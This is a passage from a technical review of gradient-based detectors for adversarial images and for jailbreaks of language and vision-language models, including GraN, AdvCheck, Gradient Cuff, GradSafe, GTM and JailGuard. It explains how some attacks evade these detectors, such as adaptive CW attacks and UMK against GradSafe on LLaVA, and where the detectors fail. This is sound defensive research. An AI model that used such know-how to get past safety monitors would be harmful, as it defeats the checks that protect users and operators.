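Using the predicted label limits what the test can detect. Suppose an attack makes the network classify a dog as a cat with probability 0.999, leaving 0.001 for "dog". The loss for the correct label is 6.9, which would reveal the attack, but the loss for the predicted label is only 0.001. The detector doesn't know the correct label, so it can compute only the smaller loss and can't measure the error directly. The size of that loss's gradient measures how easily a small change to the image would reduce the network's confidence in its answer,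 because moving the image a short distance ε in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖.

### Pixel gradients and weight gradients

The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, or 3,072 for a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. Some tests instead use the weight gradient, which has one entry for each of the network's adjustable parameters, often millions. It measures how fast the loss would change if the network changed slightly and the image stayed the same. An image close to a decision boundary should have a large gradient of either kind, because moving the image or the boundary slightly could change its label.

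The two gradients are easiest to compare in a network with a single layer, where z = Wx:

∇_x L = Wᵀ(p − e_y)

∇_W L = (p − e_y)xᵀ

Here p is the vector of probabilities, and e_y has 1 in the position of label y and 0 elsewhere. The norm of the weight gradient is ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖x‖, so in this network a brighter image has a larger weight gradient even if its label is no easier to change.

Both gradients contain the factor p − e_y. Lust and Condurache (2020) point out in *GraN* that backpropagation in a deep network also starts from this difference, so a large difference increases all the gradients computed from it.

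### Confident answers have small gradients

The factor p − e_y is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i = y, and p_i otherwise

With two labels and a probability of 0.6 for the predicted one, the vector is (−0.4, 0.4) and its norm is √(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.57. At a probability of 0.999, the vector is (−0.001, 0.001) and its norm is 0.0014. Backpropagation therefore starts with a vector 400 times smaller for the confident answer. If the rest of the network is equally sensitive in both cases, the input gradient is also 400 times smaller.

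For two labels, the input gradient of the loss has a simple relation to the margin g, the difference between the two logits:

‖∇_x L‖ = (1 − p) · ‖∇g‖

Applied to the three invented inputs that illustrated the effect of noise, this gives very different scores:

| Input | Margin g | ‖∇g‖ | 1 − p | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that stopped early | 0.5 | 100 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
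| Attack pushed further | 20 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 |

Judged by the margin gradient alone, a photograph with a margin of 8 and a margin gradient of 100 looked as suspicious as the early-stopping attack. Its loss gradient is only 0.03, so this score correctly makes it look safer. However, the pushed attack now scores far lower than the photograph, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the photograph.

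A gradient test on the loss is therefore partly a test of confidence, which the defender could read from the output without computing a gradient. The gradient adds information about the network's sensitivity, ‖∇g‖. Comparing the test with a plain confidence threshold would show how much this information helps, but neither Lust and Condurache nor the later AdvCheck study made that comparison.

### Attacks that stop and attacks that continue

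In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) measured weight gradients under six static attacks. They used small networks and three datasets: MNIST, two classes of CIFAR-10 (which they called CIFAR2), and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. The table shows how often an adversarial input had a larger gradient norm than the original input.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR2 | DREBIN |
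|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one large step | 95% | 21% | 10% |
| BIM-A, repeated steps until the label changes | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| BIM-B, a fixed number of repeated steps | 64% | 2% | 50% |
| JSMA, changes the most influential values | 99% | 99% | 40% |
| CW, looks for the smallest perturbation | 99% | 88% | not tested |
| DeepFool, heads for the nearest boundary | 99% | 100% | not tested |

Dhaliwal and Shintre conclude that gradients are larger for every attack except BIM-B, where they are smaller. Their explanation is that most attacks end close to a boundary, while BIM-B continues into a region where small changes to the network have little effect.

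The confidence formula leads to the same prediction. BIM-A and BIM-B differ only in when they stop. BIM-A stops when the wrong label has just overtaken the right one, so the network's confidence p is still low and 1 − p is large. BIM-B keeps raising the probability of the wrong label, and the gradient shrinks as that probability nears 1. On CIFAR2, the share of inputs with a larger gradient was 93% for BIM-A and 2% for BIM-B.

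The measurements don't all fit this conclusion, though. FGSM usually made the gradient smaller on CIFAR2, perhaps because its single step overshot the boundary. Its perturbations there had an average length (L2 norm) of 5.43, compared with 1.32 for BIM-A. On MNIST, even BIM-B made the gradient larger for more than half of the inputs, while on DREBIN no attack did. Detection is also harder than this comparison suggests, because a detector doesn't have the original input and must apply one threshold to every input.

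Dhaliwal and Shintre's detector for static attacks used the direction of the weight gradient, not its size. It compared this direction with the gradients at a fixed set of training examples by cosine similarity. A high similarity means that adjusting the network to fit the training example would also help it fit the new input. Adversarial inputs, including those from BIM-B, usually had a lower maximum similarity than their originals. A logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) trained on these similarities had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every attack. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was 94% or more in every case except BIM-B on MNIST, where it was 78%. These results are good evidence for using direction, but they don't show how well a test that uses only gradient size would work.

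### Adding a blurred copy

GraN's score uses only the gradient's size, measured separately in each layer. The classifier first predicts a label for the image. The detector then blurs the image slightly, runs the classifier on the blurred copy, and computes the loss of the new output against the label predicted for the original image. After backpropagation, it takes the L1 norm of the weight gradient in each layer, and a logistic regression combines these norms into one probability.

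The blurred copy helps the detector catch confident attacks. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 on the attacked picture but only 0.1 on the blurred one. With "cat" as the label, the starting vector for the blurred picture is (−0.9, 0.9). Its norm is 1.27, compared with 0.0014 without blurring. GraN is therefore a gradient test that includes a small consistency test. Lust and Condurache found that blurring improved detection but wasn't essential.

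The tests covered five static attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. AUROC was at least 0.92 for every attack on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.99 and 1.00 for four attacks and 0.85 for BIM-A.

BIM-B was easier to detect than BIM-A on all three datasets, which looks like the opposite of what the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the researchers trained a new logistic regression for each attack. If BIM-B makes gradients unusually small, the regression can learn to associate small gradients with an attack. Blurring may also have removed some of the perturbation. Lust and Condurache don't separate these effects, but the result shows that a detector trained on examples of an attack can detect it even if it shrinks the gradient, which a fixed threshold that flags only large gradients can't do.

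GraN also detected ordinary test images that the classifier had mislabelled, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93. This helps if the goal is to find doubtful predictions of any kind, but these detections are false alarms if the goal is to find attacks. The attack tests did not measure such false alarms, because the classifier had labelled all the harmless images in them correctly. The CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled about one ordinary image in eight, and many of those would presumably trigger the detector in use.

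### A gradient inside the network

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures how fast the predicted label's score changes with the output of one inner layer, rather than with the pixels or the weights. This "local gradient" is usually taken at the layer between the image-processing part of the network and its final classification layers. On one CIFAR-10 network, local gradients were up to a thousand times larger for adversarial images than for clean ones.

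The detector can be trained without collecting attacks. Random noise is added to clean images until the classifier gets them wrong, and a small neural network learns to distinguish local gradients at these noisy images from those at clean ones. Training needs only 10 to 15 clean examples and 200 to 300 noisy ones. Across six classifiers and eight attacks, the detector caught between 93% and 100% of adversarial images, with false-positive rates between 0% and 5%. But the attacks were allowed to make large changes. PGD, for example, could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 76 brightness steps, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector catches faint perturbations.

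It is also unclear what the detector measured. Chen and colleagues define the score as the output before the softmax, called the logit. In the standard design of ResNet20, one of their classifiers, only a single linear layer follows the layer they chose. The gradient of a label's logit would then be the final layer's weights for that label, which are the same for every image given that label, clean or attacked. A detector using this gradient could not reach the 96% to 100% they report for ResNet20.

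The numbers make more sense if the software computed the gradient of the probability after the softmax. With two labels, the probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the margin changes, which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Differences in confidence alone could then make gradients differ by a factor of several hundred or more. Adding noise until the label changes should also leave an image close to a decision boundary, where confidence is low. If this reading is right, the detector learned mainly to recognise uncertain answers.

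Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the local gradient close to that of the clean image. The detector still caught between 82% and 96% of these images. But the attack ran for only ten rounds, and on ImageNet the detection rate fell from 94% to 82% as the researchers gave more weight to matching the gradient. They did not test higher weights, which might have lowered the rate further.

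### A gradient test on a smoother network

A network's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize* (Oberman and Calder, 2018) adds separate penalties for the largest gradient and the average gradient during training. On CIFAR-10, using both penalties increased the median length of the perturbation needed to change a label, from 0.09 to 0.31, while the error rate on clean images rose only from 4.07% to 4.13%.

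They argue that attacks which follow gradients tend to move images into regions where the loss gradient is large, unless something penalises them for it. Since the true loss is unavailable when the network is in use, their test uses the gradient of the network's outputs:

score(x) = max_k ‖∇_x f_k(x)‖

In this formula, f_k is the output for label k. The detector computes the input gradient for each label and keeps the largest norm, so it doesn't depend on the prediction being correct. The framework treats the classifier's outputs as probabilities, so this score also shrinks as confidence rises.

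The researchers set the threshold at 2.45, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. They then perturbed correctly classified images until the network got them wrong.

| Images | Flagged | Median length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | none |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack, uses only the network's decisions | 100% | 0.36 |
| CW | 100% | 0.34 |
| CW, altered to avoid detection | 22% | 0.81 |

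The static attacks all stopped near the point where the label changed, which is the most favourable case for a gradient test, so the results don't show how the detector would do against an attack like BIM-B. For the evasive attack, Oberman and Calder added a penalty on the size of the loss gradient to the CW objective. This lowered the detection rate from 100% to 22%, still above the 6% rate for clean images.

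It isn't clear which network they tested. The CIFAR-10 network with a median distance of 0.31 had a maximum score of 2.14 on clean test images, so a threshold of 2.45 couldn't have flagged any of them. Another network had a median distance of 0.30, but its average score was 0.11. If 6% of its images had scored above 2.45, the average would have been at least 0.15. The comparison between ordinary and evasive attacks may well still hold, but it's hard to connect the figures to the effects of the training method.

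### What a larger perturbation costs the attacker

The evasive attack needed a median perturbation about 2.4 times as long as the ordinary CW attack's. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the change per pixel value rises from about 1.6 to 3.7 brightness steps. This helps the defender if a person will look at the image, or if another detector is better at catching large perturbations, as the attention-based PIP is.

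The evasive perturbations were still fairly small, though. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the common budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than twice the evasive median. An attacker who could already use that budget could often avoid this detector without exceeding it. The extra length does not hurt the attacker when nobody looks at the image, or when the attack starts from random noise instead of a photograph.

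Oberman and Calder compare good defences to codes that can be broken only with enormous effort. They count the time an attack takes as part of that effort, but they don't report the time for their evasive attack. The median perturbation length of 0.81 also comes from that single attack, which penalised the gradient of the loss, whereas the detector measured the gradient of the outputs. An attack that penalised the detector's actual score might evade it with shorter perturbations.

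How much larger a perturbation must be to evade the detector also depends on how far past the decision boundary the ordinary attack already goes. Dhaliwal and Shintre gave an attacker full knowledge of a detector that used both the norm and the direction of the weight gradient. On MNIST, the detector kept an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96, and the adaptive attacks used larger perturbations than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR2, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, and the average perturbation for CW more than doubled, from 2.01 to at least 4.47. For BIM-B, which already went well past the boundary, it rose only from 4.42 to 4.61, and the detector did no better than chance.

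## Do gradient tests work on language and multimodal models?

A classifier gives one label, so a gradient test can use the loss for that label. A generative model answers with a sequence of tokens, and the loss of a whole answer is a sum over them:

L = −Σ_i ln P(t_i | prompt, image, t_1 … t_(i−1))

Here t_i is the i-th token. The tester must choose which answer to put into the formula. If the tester uses the model's own answer, most of its tokens will have more to do with grammar and topic than with whether an attack has worked, and a long answer will add more terms than a short one.

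A fixed reply such as "Sure" avoids both problems but changes what a large gradient means. Suppose a model is about to refuse a harmful request and gives "Sure" a probability p of 0.001. The factor 1 − p, which scales the gradient of the loss, is then 0.999. If an attack raises p to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01. A test that looks for large gradients would then flag the refused request and miss the successful attack, unless the rest of the network became about 100 times more sensitive.

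Gradient Cuff and GradSafe, two detectors from 2024, get round this in different ways. Both were originally for text-only models.

### Estimating a gradient from refusals

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a harmful request on one try and answer it on the next, because it samples its words at random. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as the probability that the model doesn't refuse it. To estimate this, the detector samples N answers and looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot":

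f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

If f(x) is below 0.5, the detector rejects the prompt. This first step mostly catches prompts that the model would usually refuse. The detector then estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes around each remaining prompt. Hu and colleagues had plotted this loss for two chat models from 2023, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and found that it was much steeper around jailbreaks than around ordinary prompts.

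Backpropagation can't compute the gradient, because sampling words and searching for phrases aren't smooth operations. The detector uses random trials instead. In each trial, it draws a Gaussian vector u_i, multiplies it by a small number μ, and adds the result to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It then samples N new answers and computes f again. After P trials, the estimated gradient is

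g(x) = (1/P) Σ_i [(f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ] · u_i

The detector rejects the prompt if ‖g(x)‖ exceeds a threshold t. (The published formula lacks the factor 1/P, but the norms that Hu and colleagues report fit the version that has it.)

With their settings, N = P = 10 and μ = 0.02, the norm has a simple form. Token embeddings in the two models have 4,096 entries, so each u_i has a length of about 64, and ten such vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. If Δ_i is the change in f in trial i, then

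‖g(x)‖ ≈ 64 / (10 × 0.02) · √(Σ_i Δ_i²) = 320 · √(Σ_i Δ_i²)

The table applies this to four invented prompts, none of which the model refuses in its original form.

| Prompt | f for the original | f for the ten noisy copies | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 1.0 | nine at 1.0, one at 0.9 | 32 |
| Jailbreak that half the copies weaken | 1.0 | five at 1.0, five at 0.2 | 572 |
| Jailbreak that every copy breaks | 1.0 | all at 0 | 1,012 |
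| Jailbreak that no copy breaks | 1.0 | all at 1.0 | 0 |

In one set of measurements, the threshold was 429 for Llama-2 and 131 for Vicuna, so the detector would reject the second and third prompts on either model and pass the other two. The third row is also close to results from real attacks. Jailbreaks that end in an optimised string of characters had a median norm of 1,013 on Llama-2, the value the formula gives when noise turns ten compliant answers into refusals in every trial.

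The defender sets t using harmless prompts and a permitted false-positive rate σ, which covers both steps. With 1,000 harmless prompts and σ = 5%, the detector may reject 50. If the first step rejects 10, the defender sets t so that 40 of the remaining prompts have gradient norms above it.

### A consistency test in disguise

The simplified formula contains only differences between the original prompt's refusal rate and those of its noisy copies. Gradient Cuff is therefore a consistency test under noise, even though its score is the norm of an estimated gradient. Ten random directions are too few to recover a gradient with 4,096 entries. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but at these settings that bound allows an error of at least 60 times the gradient's length. The estimated norm can still rank prompts, because a steeper surface tends to produce larger changes in f.

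Unlike JailGuard, this test compares the altered copies with the original, so it needs no special rule for an attack that works on the original and fails on every copy. But it measures only refusals. Hijacking attacks seldom trigger refusals, so f could stay at 1 for the original and every copy, giving a score of zero.

Chance also contributes to the norm. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, with or without noise. The number of refusals will vary between batches of ten answers, and the norm will typically be about 207, which is over the Vicuna threshold. The detector is then measuring how inconsistently the model refuses the prompt, which may well be a useful warning sign but is not evidence about the gradient.

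### What the second step adds

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful instructions using six kinds of static jailbreak. The table shows the share of prompts refused, with σ set to 5%. SmoothLLM used 110 altered copies to match the number of answers Gradient Cuff samples.

| Defence | Llama-2, attacks | Llama-2, harmless | Vicuna, attacks | Vicuna, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
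| Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |

These rates overstate the detector's recall because they include prompts that the detector passed but the model refused. Even without a defence, Vicuna refused 23% of the attacks. A fairer measure counts only the attacks that still got an answer with only the first step. The gradient step stopped 61% of these on Llama-2 and 63% on Vicuna, but it also caused one to three extra refusals per 100 harmless prompts.

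On Vicuna, the full detector stopped 89% of the attacks that add an optimised string, but only 49% of those from AutoDAN, which searches for fluent prompts. It stopped 57% and 69% of the attacks from two methods in which another language model rewrites the request. This fits the expectation that attacks which work through their meaning survive noise better.

The experiment also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so its measure of success isn't independent of the detector, which looks for refusal phrases too. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the attacks' success rate on undefended Vicuna was 46% rather than 77%, and Gradient Cuff still lowered it to 13%.

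Checking a prompt takes N answers to the original and N to each of the P copies, or N(P + 1) in total. That is 110 with the default settings, or 10 if the first step rejects the prompt. Batching the answers kept the slowdown on Vicuna to about elevenfold, from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds.

If the number of answers is limited, it is better to use more noisy copies than to sample more answers per copy. Going from 10 to 40 answers raised the share of attacks refused by 13.7 percentage points when the extra answers came from new copies, but by only 2.6 points when they came from sampling the same prompts more often.

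### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, keep the loss on the reply "Sure" but ignore the size of its gradient. They backpropagate the loss to the weights of Llama-2's chat model, which shows how training would change the weights to make that reply more likely. If the prompt asks for a bomb recipe, this training would have to undo some of the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues conjecture that all harmful requests require similar weight changes, and that harmless requests require different ones.

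To find the relevant weights, they use four reference prompts, two harmful and two harmless. They split the gradient of each weight matrix into rows and columns, giving about 2.5 million slices, and average each slice over the two harmful prompts to get a reference r_s. They then compute the cosine similarity between each prompt's slices and the corresponding references, and keep a slice only if its average similarity is more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the average for the harmless prompts must be negative in these slices. About 200,000 slices pass this test.

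The score of a new prompt x is its average similarity to the references over the set S of selected slices:

score(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_(s in S) cos(∇_s L(x, "Sure"), r_s)

The detector flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. Making the whole gradient 1,000 times smaller wouldn't change this score, so GradSafe doesn't have the problem with confident attacks described at the start. The score compares directions in the space of weights, and a high score means that complying with the prompt would require the same kind of change to the weights as complying with known harmful requests. The score doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to its input, so good results from GradSafe are no evidence that adversarial inputs have large input gradients.

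Xie and colleagues compared GradSafe with Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 0.635. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889. At its fixed threshold, GradSafe caught 95% of the harmful XSTest prompts with a precision of 86%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

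Many of the prompts in these tests are undisguised harmful requests. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so their results show that GradSafe recognises harmful requests, but are weaker evidence that it recognises attacks.

GradSafe's further experiments support the idea that safety training produces the pattern. On the version of Llama-2 without this training, the method's XSTest score fell to 0.574, where guessing would get about 0.44. Pairing prompts with "I'm sorry" gave 0.914, almost as high as with "Sure", while the neutral reply "I" gave 0.687. The method seems to work best when the reply commits the model to complying or refusing.

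### GradSafe on vision-language models

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GradSafe on three models as a baseline for its own detector. The tests used GradSafe's default reference prompts, which contain no images. The harmless inputs were 400 questions about pictures from the SEED-Bench benchmark, and the attacks all aimed to get harmful requests answered. The table shows the AUROC.

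| Attack | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML, hides the request in a code split between picture and text | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| JOOD, puts the request in an unfamiliar form | 0.858 | 0.915 | 0.452 |
| HADES, uses a specially made and perturbed picture | 0.969 | 0.903 | 0.542 |
| VAJM, perturbs the picture | 0.768 | 0.987 | 0.904 |
| UMK, perturbs the picture and adds an optimised text | 0.056 | 0.966 | 0.875 |
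| Average | 0.730 | 0.953 | 0.755 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three models, GradSafe did well against every attack. It did far better on that model than JailGuard, which averaged 0.526.

On LLaVA, GradSafe does much worse than chance at detecting UMK attacks. Its AUROC is 0.056, which means a random UMK attack scores higher than a random harmless question only about 6% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag nearly all the harmless questions. With false alarms limited to 1%, GradSafe caught none of the attacks. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would raise the AUROC for UMK to 0.944, but lower it for MML from 1 to 0.

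GradSafe's average for LLaVA hides this failure. It is 0.730 with UMK and would be 0.899 without it. JailGuard's average on that model is almost the same, at 0.729, but its results varied much less, from 0.616 to 0.792. An average over five attacks describes what a defender can expect only if attackers choose among the five at random, and an attacker who knew these figures would always use UMK against GradSafe.

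### What might have reversed the score

The cause of the reversal is uncertain, but UMK may remove the gradient pattern that the reference prompts produce. The model is about to refuse those prompts, so the gradient for "Sure" mostly shifts probability from refusal words to "Sure". UMK optimises its picture and text to stop the model from refusing. If "Sure" or something like it is already the likely reply, neither part of that shift remains. An ordinary question about a picture still shares one feature with the reference prompts, because "Sure" is an unlikely reply to it. That could be why the attacks scored lower than harmless questions.

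This doesn't explain why UMK attacks scored 0.966 on Qwen2.5-VL, unless they had less control over how that model began its answers. The text UMK adds could also explain the score, because no reference prompt contains anything like it. Measuring the probability of "Sure" for each input, and running the picture and the text separately, would help decide between these explanations.

GradSafe struggles with different attacks on different models. On CogVLM, it detected UMK attacks fairly well but was close to chance on JOOD and HADES. A defender therefore can't assume that the attacks GradSafe fails on with one model will be the same on another.

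The choice of harmless inputs matters too. When Liang and colleagues replaced the SEED-Bench questions with ones from the second version of MM-Vet, the average fell to 0.608 on LLaVA and 0.637 on CogVLM, but only to 0.940 on Qwen2.5-VL. The figure for VAJM on LLaVA fell from 0.768 to 0.537. The attacks were the same, so the results fell only because the new harmless questions scored higher.

The perfect result on MML also calls for some caution. Liang and colleagues' detector gave all MML attacks on LLaVA scores between 0.44 and 0.54, while its scores for JOOD attacks ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. This suggests that MML inputs are very alike, perhaps because they share a template. GradSafe may be separating that template from ordinary questions. If so, it might be less accurate on a differently worded attack of the same kind.

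### Gradients on image tokens

When applied to a vision-language model, GradSafe still measures the direction of a weight gradient. A search found no studies that flag inputs to a generative multimodal model by the size of an image gradient. For these models, the claim that adversarial images have unusually large gradients depends on evidence from image classifiers, where the claim did not hold for attacks that continued well past the decision boundary.

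The closest work is a defence called Gradient Token Masking (GTM). Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, first masked short runs of image tokens in an adversarial picture and found that most of the tokens made no difference to the attack. Masking a few narrow stretches, however, largely stopped it. To find those tokens quickly, GTM computes a gradient norm for each one:

s_j = ‖∇_(e_j) ‖h‖ ‖

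Here e_j is the embedding of image token j, and h is the model's last internal state before it produces the first word. GTM sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest s_j to zero, and the model then answers.

The tests used images perturbed for five purposes, including making the model leak private information or do a different task. On average, GTM lowered the attacks' success rate from 91% to 0% on Qwen2-VL, from 99% to 1.6% on Phi-3-Vision, and from nearly 100% to 1.3% on LLaVA-1.5. The models' performance on harmless questions hardly changed.

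These are striking results for a defence, but GTM masks the top 5% of tokens by norm in every picture, tampered with or not, and doesn't flag any picture as adversarial. A detector based on these norms would work only if they were larger, or more concentrated in a few tokens, in adversarial pictures than in clean ones, and the success of the masking doesn't show whether they are.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a gradient based on the first word's probability can't reveal an attack if the attacker's chosen answer starts with the same word as the model's normal answer, such as "I". Such an attack need not change that probability much, and they prove that the gradients for the clean and adversarial pictures then differ only by a term proportional to the size of the perturbation. The proof doesn't fully support their conclusion, because that term isn't necessarily small. The same perturbation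 is enough to change the rest of the answer completely.

Their experiment does show that matching first words are a problem. When the first words differed, the attack succeeded 0.9% of the time after masking based on either gradient. When they matched, it succeeded 31% of the time with the probability gradient and 25% with the gradient of h, so switching to the internal state removed only a small part of the problem.

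For some models, a tester can't compute an ordinary pixel gradient. Liu and colleagues note that unified models such as Chameleon, which can both read and produce images, convert every kind of input into tokens using functions that can't be differentiated. A tester could still compute gradients at the token embeddings, but would need an approximation to carry them back to the pixels.

### Memory and access to the weights

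The memory a gradient test needs depends mainly on what it differentiates with respect to. A full weight gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, about 7 billion for Llama-2 7B. GradSafe stores references only for selected slices, but 200,000 slices of at least 4,096 numbers each still come to more than 800 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. The test must also keep intermediate results from the forward pass in memory for the backward pass. Liang and colleagues needed four graphics cards to run GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL, but only one for LLaVA and CogVLM. But GradSafe took only about a second per input, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for JailGuard.

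Gradients with respect to image tokens are much smaller. GTM increased memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 gigabytes and the time per answer from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. Gradient Cuff doesn't use a backward pass, but it generates many answers at once, which raised memory use on Vicuna from 26 to 42 gigabytes.

A customer who sends text to a commercial model can't use even Gradient Cuff, which only has to add noise to the token embeddings. Xie and colleagues couldn't try GradSafe on GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients. The company that runs a closed model could use any of these tests, and an outsider could screen prompts with GradSafe on an open model. The open model may be less reliable for screening images optimised against the closed one, since GradSafe's results for the same kind of attack varied so much between models.

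A defender who has the weights can also read the model's internal activations, which takes only a forward pass. Liang and colleagues' detector does this, and it learns from ordinary harmless and harmful inputs, without examples of attacks. Its average AUROC was above 0.999 on all three models with the SEED-Bench questions, and 0.97 to 0.98 with the MM-Vet questions. It took between 0.25 and 0.62 seconds per input, less than GradSafe on every model. *SALLIE* (2026) describes another such detector, which covers both text and images and classifies each input before the model starts to answer.

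## How many false alarms do these tests raise, and what do they cost?

JailGuard, which compares a model's answers to eight altered copies of an input, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless images in its original test. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 400 attacks and 600 harmless images. Its recall was 88.25%, so it caught 353 attacks. Its precision was 74.00%, so those 353 attacks made up 74% of the about 477 images it flagged. The other 124 were harmless, which gives a false-positive rate of 124/600, or 20.7%. The same calculation gives 13.8% for text.

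### Precision when attacks are rare

Zhang and colleagues wanted their dataset to reflect the fact that most real inputs are harmless, but attacks still make up 40% of it. Most services would presumably see a far smaller share. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

The table applies JailGuard's image rates to 100,000 images.

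| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the dataset | 35,300 | 12,400 | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 883 | 20,460 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88 | 20,646 | 0.4% |

If 1 image in 1,000 is an attack, half of the flagged images would be attacks only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.09%. A test on 600 harmless images can't confirm a rate that low, even if it produces no false alarms. *SALLIE* introduces a detector based on a model's internal activations. One version caught 97.5% of the adversarial images and flagged none of 460 harmless ones, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate goes up to 0.8%. At that upper limit, with 1 attack in 1,000 images, only about one flagged image in nine would be an attack.

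### Why harmless inputs get conflicting answers

Models usually sample their words, so even an unaltered question can get different answers each time it is asked. This matters little when the question has one short, obvious answer, but eight good replies to "Suggest a title for this photo" might have almost nothing in common.

*SALLIE* also reports tests of JailGuard that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer the altered copies, and the false-positive rates fit this pattern. JailGuard flagged 20% of harmless inputs from MM-Vet, which mostly asks for written answers, but 7% of those from HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about pictures. Among harmless text inputs, it flagged 14% of a varied set of instructions, 9% of yes-or-no questions and 1% of tasks about hotel reviews.

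An operator can remove the randomness in word choice by having the model always choose the most probable word, but the alterations would still change some answers. JailGuard's default mix rotates each copy with probability 0.34, so the chance of at least one rotation among eight copies is 1 − 0.66^8, or 96%. Each rotation can be up to 180 degrees and cuts off whatever falls outside the frame. If a user asks which way an arrow points, a rotated copy can produce a very different answer, and one such answer can be enough to trigger the detector.

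There is a 99% chance that at least one copy is blurred, which can make small print unreadable, and an 85% chance of reduced colours, which could turn a navy coat black. Some pictures are hard to read to begin with. In one harmless example, a user asks what a blurry CAPTCHA says, and the model gives three different strings that agree only on the number at the end. Because the answers are short, the part that changes makes up much of each one.

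Refusals can cause false alarms too. If a model refuses some copies of a harmless question that sounds dangerous and answers others, its responses look like those to a fragile jailbreak. Eight replies of "I'm sorry, I can't read the text" could also trigger JailGuard's refusal rule.

### Tests on newer models

The CAPTCHA example comes from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2026), in which Hua, Li and colleagues ran JailGuard on three open vision-language models. Their 1,000 harmless inputs were 550 text prompts, some chosen because they sound dangerous, and 450 photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took and asked questions about. The 900 harmful inputs were mostly text but included 200 perturbed images and 150 images containing written instructions.

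The *SALLIE* test used 1,060 harmless and 1,559 adversarial inputs, covering jailbreaks and injected instructions in text and images. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if 1 input in 100 were an attack.

| Test of JailGuard | Model supplying the answers | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, images | MiniGPT-4 | 88% | 21% | 4% |
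| Zhang and colleagues, text | GPT-3.5 | 86% | 14% | 6% |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | LLaVA-1.6 | 86% | 35% | 2% |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | Qwen2.5-VL | 64% | 52% | 1% |
| Hua and colleagues, mixed | InternVL3 | 60% | 22% | 3% |
| *SALLIE*, images | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 51% | 13% | 4% |
| *SALLIE*, text | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43% | 8% | 5% |

Gemini's lower false-positive rates hardly improve precision, because recall is lower as well.

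Both groups were proposing rival detectors, and neither retuned JailGuard, although Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning it for each system. Hua and colleagues calibrated their own detectors on validation data but kept JailGuard's default thresholds, and they say that their configuration might be "suboptimal". *SALLIE* calibrated most of the competing detectors but did not change JailGuard's thresholds.

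The recall figures are also hard to compare with the original ones. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the target model, whereas the later tests label inputs by their source dataset, whether or not the attack works. Hua and colleagues also leave the refusal rule out of their description of JailGuard, and they count some attacks as missed because the model consistently refused them. These differences make JailGuard's recall look worse, but they don't explain the false alarms, which the refusal rule would, if anything, have increased.

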